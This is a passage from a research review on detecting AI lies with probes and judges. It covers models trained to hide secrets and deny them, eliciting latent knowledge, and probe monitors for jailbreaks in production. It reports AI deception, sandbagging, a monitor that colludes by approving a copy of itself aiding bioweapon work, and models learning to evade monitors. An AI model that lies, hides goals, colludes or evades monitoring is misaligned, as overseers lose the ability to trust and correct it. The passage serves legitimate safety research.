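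The high AUROC of the benchmark's falsification probe doesn't help with this either. The researchers replayed transcripts written by Gemini through GLM-4.7-Flash and probed GLM's activations. The probe therefore had no access to Gemini's internal state and could detect only what GLM picked up from reading Gemini's reports.

### The AI Security Institute's study

Cooney and colleagues compared detectors on two kinds of lie. For prompted lies, they asked 31 models (2 billion to 1 trillion parameters) trivia questions under prompts that encouraged either honesty or lying. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. For trained lies, they used the 13 models with hidden behaviours described earlier, and kept only replies where the model's reasoning showed the hidden belief.

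They tested four detectors:

- a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, that reads the conversation and the model's reasoning but not its system prompt
- Apollo's probe, trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest
- the Did-You-Lie probe, which the researchers developed for this study
- a classifier that asks 50 unrelated yes/no questions after the reply and uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no"

To train the Did-You-Lie probe, the researchers asked the model which country a city is in and told it to answer honestly, lie and then confess, or lie and then deny it. They then asked "Did you lie in the last message?" and trained the probe on the activation at the model's "yes" or "no". Apollo's probe instead reads activations from the original reply.

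On prompted lies, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, but the trend was loose, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.73 on Kimi K2.6, the most capable model in the comparison, against a median of 0.82. For the judge, part of the trend probably comes from whether a model writes out its reasoning. The judge's four lowest scores, between 0.52 and 0.60, were on Llama 3.3 70B and older Gemma models, which don't write out their reasoning.

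The table shows balanced accuracy for the two models on which the researchers based their trained models. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Prompted lies, Qwen 3.5 27B | Prompted lies, Qwen 3.6 27B | Trained models, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reading the reasoning | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Apollo's probe | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

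The prompted medians given earlier for the two probes come from the paper's summary and don't match the paper's scores for these two models. According to the table, the Did-You-Lie probe lost more accuracy than the summary suggests. The judge's score of 0.82 is also inflated, because the researchers had selected replies in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

To find out whether the training caused the drop, the researchers gave an ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B the prompts they had used to create the models with a secret about the user's gender. Apollo's probe and the unrelated questions still scored about 0.5, so they failed on this kind of lie even without the training. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, and Cooney and colleagues attribute its lower score on the trained models to the training. Alternatively, the probe may have partly detected the instruction to deny the secret, which only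 the prompted model had in its context.

The study also found an error in how Apollo's researchers calculated detection rates at a 1% false-alarm rate. Their released code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, pooled across replies, instead of each reply's average score. With the threshold set as the paper describes, the detection rate on the role-play test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The error doesn't affect the probe's AUROCs.

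Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors might help as one auditing tool among several, but can't support a confident claim about what a model believes.

### Training a language model to detect lies

Hopkins and colleagues trained the language model itself instead of a probe. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a conversation and answer A or B when asked whether the assistant had lied. On the kinds of lie in the training data, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other kinds it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than the same model with a suitable prompt.

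The detectors worked on new lies that resembled the ones they were trained on. Training them on a model's false claims that it couldn't read pictures made of text characters helped them detect when a model played chess badly on purpose, since both involve pretending to lack an ability. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Adding more kinds of lie to the training data didn't help either.

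The model may have been unable to recognise some of its labelled lies as lies. In one setting, earlier examples taught the model that a star marks the right answer. It then chose a wrong answer that had a star and gave a reason that didn't mention the star. Hopkins and colleagues labelled the explanation a lie, but acknowledge that the model may not have known why it chose that answer.

Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts and no fine-tuning. These scores may overstate how well it detects lies, because GPT-5 assigned the final labels. A large model that judges conversations much as GPT-5 does would agree with these labels even where they are wrong.

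### A competition between detectors

In July 2026, 19 teams entered Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), a lie-detection competition with $50,000 in prizes. The organisers used the definition and labelling method of *Liars' Bench*, and nine separate teams produced the data. In one track, detectors could read the conversations, question the suspect model and use a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, as a judge. In the other, they could also use the suspect's activations and output probabilities. Detectors had 30 minutes to process each set of 400 conversations, without internet access.

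EleutherAI, a research organisation that competed in both tracks, published its scores on the two validation sets, Iris and Notus. The table gives the average AUROC over three families of suspect model.

| Detector | Access to internals | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' judge | No | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Organisers' best probe on average | Yes | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| EleutherAI | No | 0.97 | 0.88 |
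| EleutherAI | Yes | 0.99 | 0.90 |

A simple judge was already enough for Iris, so only Notus gives much information about the better detectors. A rival team, SAIN, overtook EleutherAI on the last day, with averages of about 0.95 without model internals and 0.97 with them. The organisers had not yet announced the results on the hidden test data when EleutherAI published its account.

EleutherAI's detector is mainly a fact-checker. The judge answers the question without seeing the suspect's reply, lists the claims in the reply, and decides whether any of them is false or misleading. The version with internals added the probabilities the suspect gave to "yes" and "no" when it was asked whether the reply was honest. It used a probe only for conversations with tools in which the judge found no claim to check. The small improvement from internals is therefore not good evidence for probes. When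 EleutherAI later tested five probes on 28 collections of lies and honest replies, each probe tended to rate honest replies as more deceptive than lies in at least one collection.

Fact-checking works on these labels because models usually believe the truth about common facts, so a false statement is usually one the model believes is false. In a further experiment, EleutherAI chose 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, then inserted the same reply after each one, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." Judges still separated the false denials from the true ones with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Checking whether Qwen 3.5 9B could answer the question itself gave about 0.82. The judges were probably using their own knowledge to estimate Gemma's, which would fail for facts that only the tested model knows, including its own hidden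 goals.

### Do trained liars resemble natural ones?

Tests of lie detectors are meant to show how the detectors would perform on a capable model that has come to lie on its own. Nobody has labelled examples of such a model, so researchers use models they have trained to lie.

One argument for testing lie detectors on models trained to hide a fact is that the researchers know what the fact is. The better examples of these models also use the fact in new tasks. For instance, a model trained to keep the user's gender secret chose the feminine form in a French translation, which is hard to explain if the model had only memorised a denial. Emergent misalignment also shows that fine-tuning can change a model more broadly than its training data would suggest, so training a model to hide a fact might produce a real strategy of deception.

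Cooney and colleagues acknowledge, however, that their models probably still resemble prompted ones, because the models were trained on replies that the original model had written under a prompt. A model could start lying at any stage of its training, and its activations might then look different. All 13 models also come from two closely related Qwen models, and none was trained against a detector. They reason openly about what they are hiding, which a model that had learned to lie to avoid being caught would have an incentive not to do. Such a model might also recognise a test and lie more clumsily there than in deployment.

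The Did-You-Lie probe did much better on prompted secrets than on trained ones, which suggests that the origin of a lie affects how well a probe detects it. A good score on models trained to keep secrets is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on models that lie for other reasons. A bad score is more informative, because it shows that the detector doesn't work on every kind of lie.

Studying agents in ordinary use would avoid artificial training, and their actions can be evidence of what they believe. But *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* warns that these cases can be even harder to label, because an agent's actions have more possible explanations. A more controlled test would give several models the same secret by different methods, such as documents, rewards and prompts, and then try the detector on models given the secret by a method not used in its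 training. If it still worked, we would have more reason to expect it to work on a model that nobody had trained to lie.

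## What does this mean for eliciting knowledge a model does not report?

A lie detector judges a statement the model has made. Sometimes people want to learn a fact the model hasn't stated, or one they couldn't check if the model stated it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with a story about a diamond.

### The diamond and the camera

An AI system guards a diamond in a vault whose machinery is too complicated for the owners to operate. Part of the system, the predictor, takes recent camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches many sequences for one whose predicted footage looks good to people. But the predicted footage looks just as good for a sequence that lets a thief take the diamond and feeds the camera a false picture as for one that stops the thief.

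Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must in some sense know about the tampering, or it couldn't predict that the camera would still show a diamond after the theft. They consider training a reporter, an extra component that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" A probe can be a simple reporter. People can label only situations they understand, so they would train the reporter on those and hope that it also answers honestly in the others.

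Two different reporters would do equally well in training. The direct translator converts the predictor's inferences into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the actions and the footage. The table gives their answers to the question about the diamond.

| Diamond | Camera | Footage | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In place | Working | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
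| Stolen | Working | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| In place | Secretly tampered with | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Stolen | Secretly tampered with | Diamond | No | Yes |

The two reporters disagree only in the last row, which a person would label "yes". If the training data include that row, they favour the simulator. If the training data leave it out, both reporters fit perfectly, as in Jayabahu's perfect aliasing. Adding examples of clumsy tampering doesn't help, because people notice it and the simulator predicts that they will.

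The translation may also be hard. In one of the report's examples, people think of the diamond as "inside the vault" or "out of the country", while the predictor records what is at each point in space. If each point had its own number for "a diamond is here", a linear probe could add up the numbers for the points inside the vault, but a real model may not represent the world in such a convenient way.

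### Unused facts and undetected ones

If an activation contains an accurate trace of the theft, the owners can learn of the theft from a probe even if the trace has no effect on the system's plans.

A probe can be useful without being more accurate than people, as long as it makes different mistakes. Suppose people get 10% of yes/no questions wrong and the probe gets 20% wrong, independently. They will agree on 74% of questions, and only 2.7% of those shared answers will be wrong. A human simulator would make the same mistakes as people, so its agreement would not make an answer more likely to be right.

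Nothing keeps an unused trace accurate. If the predictor relied on a wrong fact, its predictions would get worse and training would tend to correct the error. But an unused trace could stop tracking the theft in a new situation without affecting the predictions.

A plan is more dangerous when it depends on a fact that no probe finds, perhaps because the model stores it nonlinearly. The owners see a diamond on the screen and get no alarm from the probe. Using the probe to reject plans could leave them with the worst ones. Suppose ten of a thousand good-looking plans involve tampering and the probe detects nine. The system would still choose the tenth if it had the best predicted footage.

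### Decoding who does what

A probe for a single fact has little use if the owners don't know which fact to look for. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) instead decode whole statements from a model's activations as it reads a text. For example, they aim to recover WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist) when the model reads "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist."

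Training a separate probe for every statement would be impractical, since 50 names and 50 jobs already give 2,500 combinations. The researchers therefore train one probe each for names, countries, jobs and foods. Each probe assigns a value such as "nurse" to a token's activation, or no value if nothing matches well enough.

The next step is to match jobs to people. Earlier work by Feng and Steinhardt had found that activations contain a binding vector as well as their content:

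activation at "Greg" = content for Greg + binding vector for the first pair

activation at "nurse" = content for nurse + binding vector for the first pair

The two binding vectors correspond but aren't identical. To find where the model stores them, the researchers erased the difference between the two pairs, so that the model's answers about who had which property were no better than chance. They then looked for pairs of small changes, one at a name and one at a property, that restored the correct answers. This gave them 50 directions in a 5,120-dimensional space. To decode a statement, they compared the activation at "nurse" with the activation at each name along these directions, and chose the name that matched most closely.

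The researchers tested the method on Tulu-2-13b, an older model based on Llama 2. Each text stated six facts about two people. The score is the number of statements that are both decoded and true, divided by the number that are decoded, true or both. Decoding five statements correctly and one incorrectly gives 5/7, or 0.71. Identifying every property but guessing which person it belongs to gives about 3/9, or 0.33. For comparison, they scored the model's answers to questions about the text.

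| Text | Model's answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Stories in Spanish | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Simple sentences after "Always answer the opposite." | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Short stories after the same instruction | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Stories in Spanish, model trained to answer them wrongly | 0.00 | 0.68 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that language models often represent a text faithfully even when they answer unfaithfully. The last row is the best evidence for this, but the probes decoded all six facts correctly in only 9% of those texts, compared with 26% before the extra training.

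The probes read activations from the text, while the wrong answers come after a later question. The result therefore shows that the model represented the facts, but not whether or how it used them when it answered. The facts were also stated in the text, so the experiment can't distinguish a reporter that translates the model's knowledge from one that predicts what a careful reader would conclude, since both would get the same score.

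A test of gender bias shows that the activations a probe reads can also contain errors. The texts stated the gender of people in stereotypically male or female jobs. The probe readings were still biased, though less so than the model's answers.

### Quirky models

In an earlier experiment, the models' answers differed from the truth on harder questions. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained 96 models, each on one of 12 kinds of question. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it mentioned Bob. On addition questions, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he would accept 34 + 25 = 69.

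The researchers trained probes on Alice's easy questions, which the model answers correctly, and tested them on Bob's hard ones. Probes in the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, while those in later layers sometimes followed the model's wrong answer. To choose a layer without using labels for Bob's questions, the researchers took the earliest one where the probe's advantage over guessing on Alice's easy questions was at least 95% of the best layer's.

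The best probe predicted the truth on Bob's hard questions with an average AUROC of 0.79. Probes trained to give Bob's answers scored 0.53, and probes trained and tested on correct answers in Alice's contexts scored 0.87, so the best probe recovered about three quarters of the gap between those two scores. The share recovered varied widely by topic. It was 92% for questions about which hemisphere a city is in, but only 40% for science questions. Burns and colleagues' method recovered 54% when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the data, which is how its designers meant it to be used.

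Mallen and colleagues also tried to flag untrustworthy answers by measuring how far a prompt's probe readings were from those on Alice's easy questions. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that the detector was partly recognising the name Alice. They used 16 names for each role and tested the detectors on names that were not in the training data. Detection became harder on nearly every task, and no detector worked for all models and tasks. Three of the four detectors with access to unlabelled test data did slightly better when Alice and Bob gave the same answer than when they disagreed. An alarm from these detectors therefore indicates an unusual context, and the answer may still be right.

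### Work since the quirky models

Several later studies try to recover facts that a model withholds. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. They recovered the word both from the model's activations and by prompting alone. One of the prompting methods in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* gets a model to write the user's side of the conversation, where it may be more likely to reveal what it withholds. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona in the same model to report what the first one knows.

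*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses Qwen3 models, whose developers trained them to conceal facts about politically sensitive subjects. Such censorship is a more realistic test than a secret planted for an experiment. The most effective methods, none of which requires a probe, were starting the model's answer for it, showing it examples of honest answers and training it to be honest. All these studies score success against a secret that the researchers already know.

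Other studies try to get correct answers where human labels are poor. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for a set of consistent labels that the model can easily predict from one another. On one task, this gave about 80% accuracy, while five human annotators reached 60%. The method failed when the researchers defined good poems as those that mention the sun, because the model had no basis for connecting the two.

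The method finds whichever concept is most prominent in the model, which may not be truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, using Llama 3.1 models and probes and prompting methods that use either no labels or only labels for easy tasks. Adding a character who randomly agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points, while changing the tense of a solution lowered it by less than 2 for most methods. On the task of judging whether political claims were true, nearly every method produced labels that matched the claims' political leaning better than their accuracy.

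A character's opinion is close to what a human simulator would report, so these failures are the kind that Christiano and colleagues warned about. But a probe trained only to recognise which of two numbers is larger detected malicious computer commands with an AUROC of 0.87 on the 70B model and 0.67 on the 8B model.

### Facts that nobody can check

When researchers test a method on hard questions, they know the answers and withhold them from the probe. This is a sensible way to compare methods, and a probe that fails is unlikely to deserve trust elsewhere. But passing doesn't show whether the vault owners' reporter is the translator or the simulator, because any example the owners can label correctly comes from the first three rows of the table, where the two agree. More such examples, or a better score on them, can't show which one they have either.

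The quirky models don't settle this either. The experiments tested whether probes tracked the truth or the model's answer, and included no human belief that differed from both. The name in the prompt also indicated the contexts in which the model would make errors. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that a model might instead use a single mechanism in every context that departs from the truth only on questions people can't check. There would then be no honest context in which to train the probe.

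A causal test could add evidence because it doesn't need a correct label. Suppose the predictor's internal state includes a hidden theft, and probes have found separate directions for the diamond and the camera. Researchers could edit one at a time and watch the predicted footage:

| Edit to the predictor's state | Expected footage if the probes are translators |
|---|---|
| None | Diamond |
| Camera changed to "working" | Empty pedestal |
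| Diamond changed to "in place" | Diamond |
| Both changed | Diamond |

Researchers can check for this pattern without knowing where the diamond is. A direction that only encodes how safe the scene looks would probably not produce it, since making the camera show the real scene should make the footage look worse. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a less specific test, which rewards reporters for being sensitive to differences between worlds with identical footage. A reporter could pass that test by responding to an irrelevant difference, such as the temperature in the corridor.

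The experiments so far cover only parts of such a test. Feng and colleagues swapped the binding information of two names in texts about three people, and the model then swapped those two people's properties in its answers. This shows that the model uses the binding information when it answers normally. Repeating the swap on the model trained to answer wrongly in Spanish would show whether its false answers also depend on that information.

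Mallen and colleagues reflected activations to the other side of their average along a probe's direction. This changed Bob's answers much more when the direction was the difference between the average activations for true and false examples than when it came from logistic regression. But it is unclear whether his answers should have changed. Bob decides which hemisphere a city is in from its longitude, so changing the model's belief about whether the city is in the north should not affect his answer. A large effect may mean that the direction also carries Bob's answer.

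Even the full test could show only that the predictions depend on what the probes read. If the predictor represents the theft wrongly, the predicted footage would follow the same pattern and the probe would read the same error. The test also needs a direction to edit, so it can't reveal tampering that no probe has found. If the probes read a hidden theft but the diamond stays in the predicted footage after the camera's state is edited to "working", that could be a warning that the predictor also represents the tampering somewhere else.

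## Must a probe be causally validated before it is used for oversight?

A developer can use a probe's readings to decide whether to block a reply, release a model or reward an answer during training. Researchers have mostly tested probes for these purposes by comparing their readings with labels. Causal validation would add interventions such as steering and ablation, to check that the model uses what the probe reads. The argument for requiring it goes like this:

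1. Oversight meets situations unlike the probe's training data.
2. In those situations, a feature that merely accompanied the right information during training can come apart from the information the model uses.
3. Only interventions on the model can show which of the two the probe reads.
4. Therefore, accuracy on labelled data does not justify trusting a probe for oversight.

### Are the premises true?

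Experience at Google DeepMind supports the premise about unfamiliar situations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. When trained on short prompts, existing kinds of probe did not generalise well to long ones. Training on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much.

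Developers can test a probe under more realistic conditions by running it on real traffic before letting it block anything. This limits how many false alarms can go unnoticed, because nearly all traffic is harmless. Developers learn much less about missed attacks, because an attack that gets past the probe is usually unlabelled.

The feature a probe reads can also differ from what the model uses. Jayabahu's ally-trained probe went from near-perfect readings to an AUROC of 0.006 when the model had to deceive a rival. But a probe that reads what the model uses isn't necessarily safe. A model playing a character may act on what the character believes, and a probe that reads those beliefs would mislead an overseer who wants to know the facts.

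A probe can also fail for reasons unrelated to which feature it reads. A simple probe averages its score over all tokens in a prompt. Suppose each harmful token scores +4, every other token scores −1, and the alarm goes off above zero. A 40-token prompt with 20 harmful tokens averages 1.5 and triggers the alarm. If the same 20 tokens are in a 10,000-token prompt, the average is −0.99 and the alarm does not go off. Steering at the harmful tokens could work in both cases and not reveal this problem. Kramár and colleagues did better on long prompts with probes that use the highest token scores instead of an average.

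Only interventions can show whether a model uses the information a probe detects, but researchers can often determine which property the probe tracks by using better test examples. Von Klinski and colleagues separated truth from compliance by testing correct answers that broke a formatting rule. New examples also revealed the failures on negated sentences and in the secret-bit game, without any intervention on the activations.

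The argument is therefore a good reason to distrust accuracy on familiar data, but a causal test isn't always needed to fix the problem. Overseers need evidence from conditions like those in which they will use the probe. Whether that evidence must include interventions depends on what they want to conclude from a reading.

### An alarm can work without reading a cause

A probe that detects misuse can work like a smoke alarm, which responds to an effect of fire and works because smoke reliably accompanies fire. The probe may be most useful when the model doesn't act on what the probe reads. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model helps with something it should refuse. If the activations still show that the request is harmful, a probe can stop the reply even though this information didn't make the model refuse.

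Causal tests can also be misleading about how well a detector works. As the steering experiments showed, an intervention can succeed by favouring one answer regardless of the facts, or fail because the model has a second copy of the information. A developer who relied on such tests alone might deploy a poor detector or reject a good one.

Even when a causal test correctly identifies a direction that the model uses, that direction can make a poor detector. Suppose that whether a model warns a user depends on one coordinate of its activations. Danger raises this coordinate by 1 and its absence lowers it by 1, but the urgency of the user's tone also shifts it, with a standard deviation of 3. Steering along the coordinate changes the model's warnings, yet a probe that reads it has an AUROC of only 0.68. A second coordinate, which the model doesn't use, shifts by the same amounts with danger,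 but its noise has a standard deviation of only 0.5. A probe on that coordinate has an AUROC of 0.998.

Real probes show a milder version of this trade-off. Shafran and Geva's probes lost a little accuracy when restricted to directions that affect the output, and in Jayabahu's game the better truth probe had less influence on behaviour.

Supporters of causal validation can reply that a correlation is only as dependable as the reason behind it. Engineers know why fires produce smoke, so they can predict which fires an alarm will miss. Someone who knows only that a probe has worked so far can't predict when it will fail. This is a good reason to study how a probe works, but a successful steering test provides only a small part of that understanding.

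The usual alternative to a probe is a language model that reads the text, and developers judge these monitors by their accuracy too. The deception team at FAR.AI, a research organisation, built one that was accurate on nearly all inputs but always approved transcripts in which a copy of itself helped to develop biological weapons (*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, 2026). An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss this. The team points out that a linear probe has no goals that could lead it to collude. If probes must be causally validated before use, it is hard to see why language-model monitors should be exempt.

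### Misuse probes in production

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has tested a probe as the first stage of a system against jailbreaks. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how it looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 is writing its reply. If the score is high enough, a second language model reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

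final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × language model score

The researchers tested the system on real traffic for a month. They also paid people to red-team it (look for jailbreaks) for about 1,700 hours. The first row of the table comes from an earlier test of a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, which used about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Attack success rate against the probe alone, at a threshold that refuses 0.1% of ordinary chats | About 1.4% |
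| Real traffic that the probe sent to the second stage | About 5.5% |
| Real traffic flagged for refusal by the whole system | 0.05% |
| Serious weaknesses found by red-teaming | 1 in about 198,000 attempts |

An attack counted as a serious weakness if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. No attack got such answers to all eight.

The second stage flagged fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges that the probe sent to it. This many false alarms is acceptable because the probe's alarm only triggers a closer look. A similar system that used a small language model as its first stage flagged slightly less traffic (0.036%) but cost eight times as much to run.

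The 0.05% includes both correct and mistaken refusals and doesn't measure how much harmful traffic got through. The recorded attacks were not designed to get past this probe, so the 1.4% may be too low for attackers who adapt. The red-teaming is better evidence about such attackers because people were attacking the complete system.

Google's best probes did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro when those models were prompted to classify requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues also tested a combined method that used the probe's classification when its score was very high or very low and sent the rest to Flash. With Flash deciding 8% of cases, the error was lower than for either method alone, although the error bars were wide. The error is a weighted combination of false alarms and missed attacks that counts false alarms more heavily. They acknowledge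 that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the probe. Their findings informed the misuse probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

Both teams judged their probes by how well they predicted labels. This is a reasonable standard for misuse because people can read an exchange and decide whether it contains instructions for a weapon. The blog post *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* argues that probes only postpone the need to understand a model until someone has to validate the probe. It concludes that the text is usually enough to check a probe's answer about jailbreaks, but that validating a probe for deception that doesn't show in the text will require better behavioural tests or a better understanding of the model's internal mechanisms.

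### Flagging outputs for review

When a probe selects replies for someone to check, the main question is how many alarms are real. This depends heavily on how common lies are. Suppose a model lies in 1 of every 1,000 answers, and a probe detects 95% of lies and raises false alarms on 1% of honest answers. Out of 100,000 answers:

| | Answers | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Lies | 100 | 95 |
| Honest answers | 99,900 | 999 |
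| Total | 100,000 | 1,094 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are real, or about 9%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.095%.

A second detector with the same error rates would help much more if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. About 90 lies and 10 honest answers would then set off both detectors, so 90% of the shared alarms would be real. But two detectors that both react to discussion of deception will often make the same mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores agreed less with a language-model classifier's scores than two such classifiers' scores did with each other. This may explain why combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers.

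The developer needs to measure the probe's false-alarm rate on real traffic and its detection rate on realistic lies, and causal validation would not change either number. If lies are rare, the overall alarm rate is a good estimate of the false-alarm rate. The detection rate is harder to measure because that requires lies that someone has already identified.

### Auditing a model before release

Auditors have to reach a conclusion about a whole model, often from its answers to questions about its own goals. Suppose a model denies having a hidden goal and the probe gives the denial a score of 0.7. That score would be suspicious if honest models scored between 0.1 and 0.3, but unremarkable if they scored between 0.5 and 0.8. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* argues that auditors therefore need scores from a range of harmless models. These scores are hard to compare because models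 trained by different methods also differ in the length, style and language of their answers.

A probe that has not been causally validated can still be useful for starting an investigation. FAR.AI's deception team trained a model to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answered a physics question, and to deny having this goal unless the questioner gave a password. An auditor who only asked the model about its goals would get convincing denials. If a probe flagged one of these denials, the auditor could ask physics questions and count how often the word appeared. The count would be evidence of the behaviour whether or not anyone had causally validated the probe.

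Causal tests are more valuable when a probe reading is the only evidence a developer has for deciding whether to delay a release. They are also more practical before release than during live monitoring, because auditors can run the same prompts many times with different interventions.

FAR.AI's team hopes that reliable lie detection would let developers find alignment failures during evaluation and correct them by changing the training. But developers who keep changing the training until the probe stops flagging the model are selecting partly for low probe scores. They would need to check the final model with a detector that played no part in that selection.

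### Supplying a training signal

In preference learning, a labeller chooses between two answers, a reward model learns to predict such choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A labeller who doesn't recognise a lie may choose the answer that contains it. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* tests whether a probe can help by flagging suspicious answers for a more careful labeller.

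The researchers used DolusChat, which pairs a truthful and a deceptive answer to each prompt. A linear probe read each answer's activations at the model's middle layer. Simulated labellers then scored an undetected lie 2, a truthful answer 1 and a flagged lie −1. The scores determined how often the lie won the comparison:

chance of choosing the lie = e^(score of the lie) / (e^(score of the lie) + e^(score of the truth))

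An undetected lie therefore beat the truth 73% of the time, while a flagged lie beat it 12% of the time. The probe affected only these comparisons and was not part of the reward during the final stage of training.

When the probe was set to catch 99% of lies, undetected lies made up 34% of answers from the trained 1B-parameter Llama model and 14% from the 405B model. This improvement probably isn't mainly due to a better probe, since the probe's AUROC was above 0.98 at every size and the larger models already lied less before the final stage of training. The 405B figure comes from a single training run. But the researchers counted a lie as detected only if the probe scored it above 0.999, so an ordinary threshold might have caught some of the 14%.

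The method depends on training the probe on suitable data. When the researchers trained probes for the Qwen models on MASK instead of DolusChat and set them to catch 90% of lies, the probes flagged more than 30% of DolusChat's truthful answers. In one variant, flagged answers receive a low score without further checking, so false alarms penalise truthful answers. Even with many false alarms, this variant produced about as few undetected lies as the original method.

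The probe did much worse on lies that nobody had asked for. In this test, Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters wrote their own answers, usually with an added instruction when the answer was meant to be deceptive. The researchers measured how often a deceptive answer scored higher than the truthful answer to the same prompt. This measure is like an AUROC restricted to answers that share a prompt.

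| Kind of deception | Paired score |
|---|---|
| Instructed | 0.90–1.00 |
| Uninstructed | 0.53–0.72 |

The researchers don't regard this as strong evidence that the probe is broken, because the uninstructed lies were subtle. In one example, a religious leader asks whether donation shipments are safe. Both the "truthful" and the "deceptive" answer disclose, in nearly the same words, that explosives passed through the system undetected, so it is unclear whether the "deceptive" answer should count as a lie. Still, a model that learns to lie because lying is rewarded will lie without being told to, so the uninstructed cases are closer to what the method has to prevent.

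Models can also learn to evade a monitor when training directly rewards them for low scores. Developers who use a probe in training therefore have to keep testing it as the model changes. In this study, replacing the probe with one trained on the final model's activations made little difference to the measured rate of undetected lies.

The case for causal validation is stronger when a probe is used in training than when it only raises an alarm, because training changes the model in response to whatever the probe detects. If the probe detects a guarded tone rather than lying itself, training may produce a model that lies in an open tone. A useful test is to steer the model along the probe's direction and check whether its answers become more truthful or only sound different. This wouldn't guarantee how training will turn out, but it could reveal a badly chosen direction before training begins.

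### Supporting a claim that a model is honest

A claim that a model is honest relies on the absence of alarms, so it depends on how often the probe would detect the lies this particular model might tell. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal and would lie about it. The probe gives false alarms on 1% of honest denials. When asked, the model denies having such a goal, and no alarm goes off.

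| Share of such lies the probe detects | Remaining chance of a hidden goal |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 2% | 9.9% |

The preference-learning study found a detection rate of 2% for uninstructed lies by the 70B model. At that rate, an auditor learns almost nothing from the absence of an alarm. Repeating the question doesn't help much if the probe misses this kind of lie every time.

The best reason to demand causal evidence is that prediction tests can't cover every lie a model might tell, because nobody has labelled examples of them all. FAR.AI's deception team argues that strategic deception probably requires a strong and consistent internal representation of both the concealed truth and the fact that the model is deceiving someone. A probe that reads information a model needs in order to lie should also detect lies unlike those in its tests.

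To support a claim of honesty, researchers would have to show that removing the information consistently stops the model from lying across many tasks, without simply making it unable to answer. They would also have to rule out other ways the model could tell the same lies. None of the experiments described so far does this. The usual causal validation is not enough, because a successful steering test would show only that the model can use the direction under the tested conditions. FAR.AI's team considers it risky to deploy an untrusted model and rely on lie detection alone.

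The pressure to rely on probes may increase as written reasoning becomes less informative. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe monitoring that depends on written reasoning as fragile. They cite incidents in which developers accidentally put training pressure on a model's reasoning, and evidence that models can do more reasoning without writing it out. They therefore compared their sabotage probes with monitors that see only an agent's actions.

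Google and Anthropic have written about using probes to detect misuse by users, which is much easier to check than a model's honesty. FAR.AI's team asks developers to publish more about how they ensure alignment during post-training, which follows a model's initial training on text, and about how well their monitoring works at scale. The team says outside researchers are building tests of honesty without knowing what developers have already learned.
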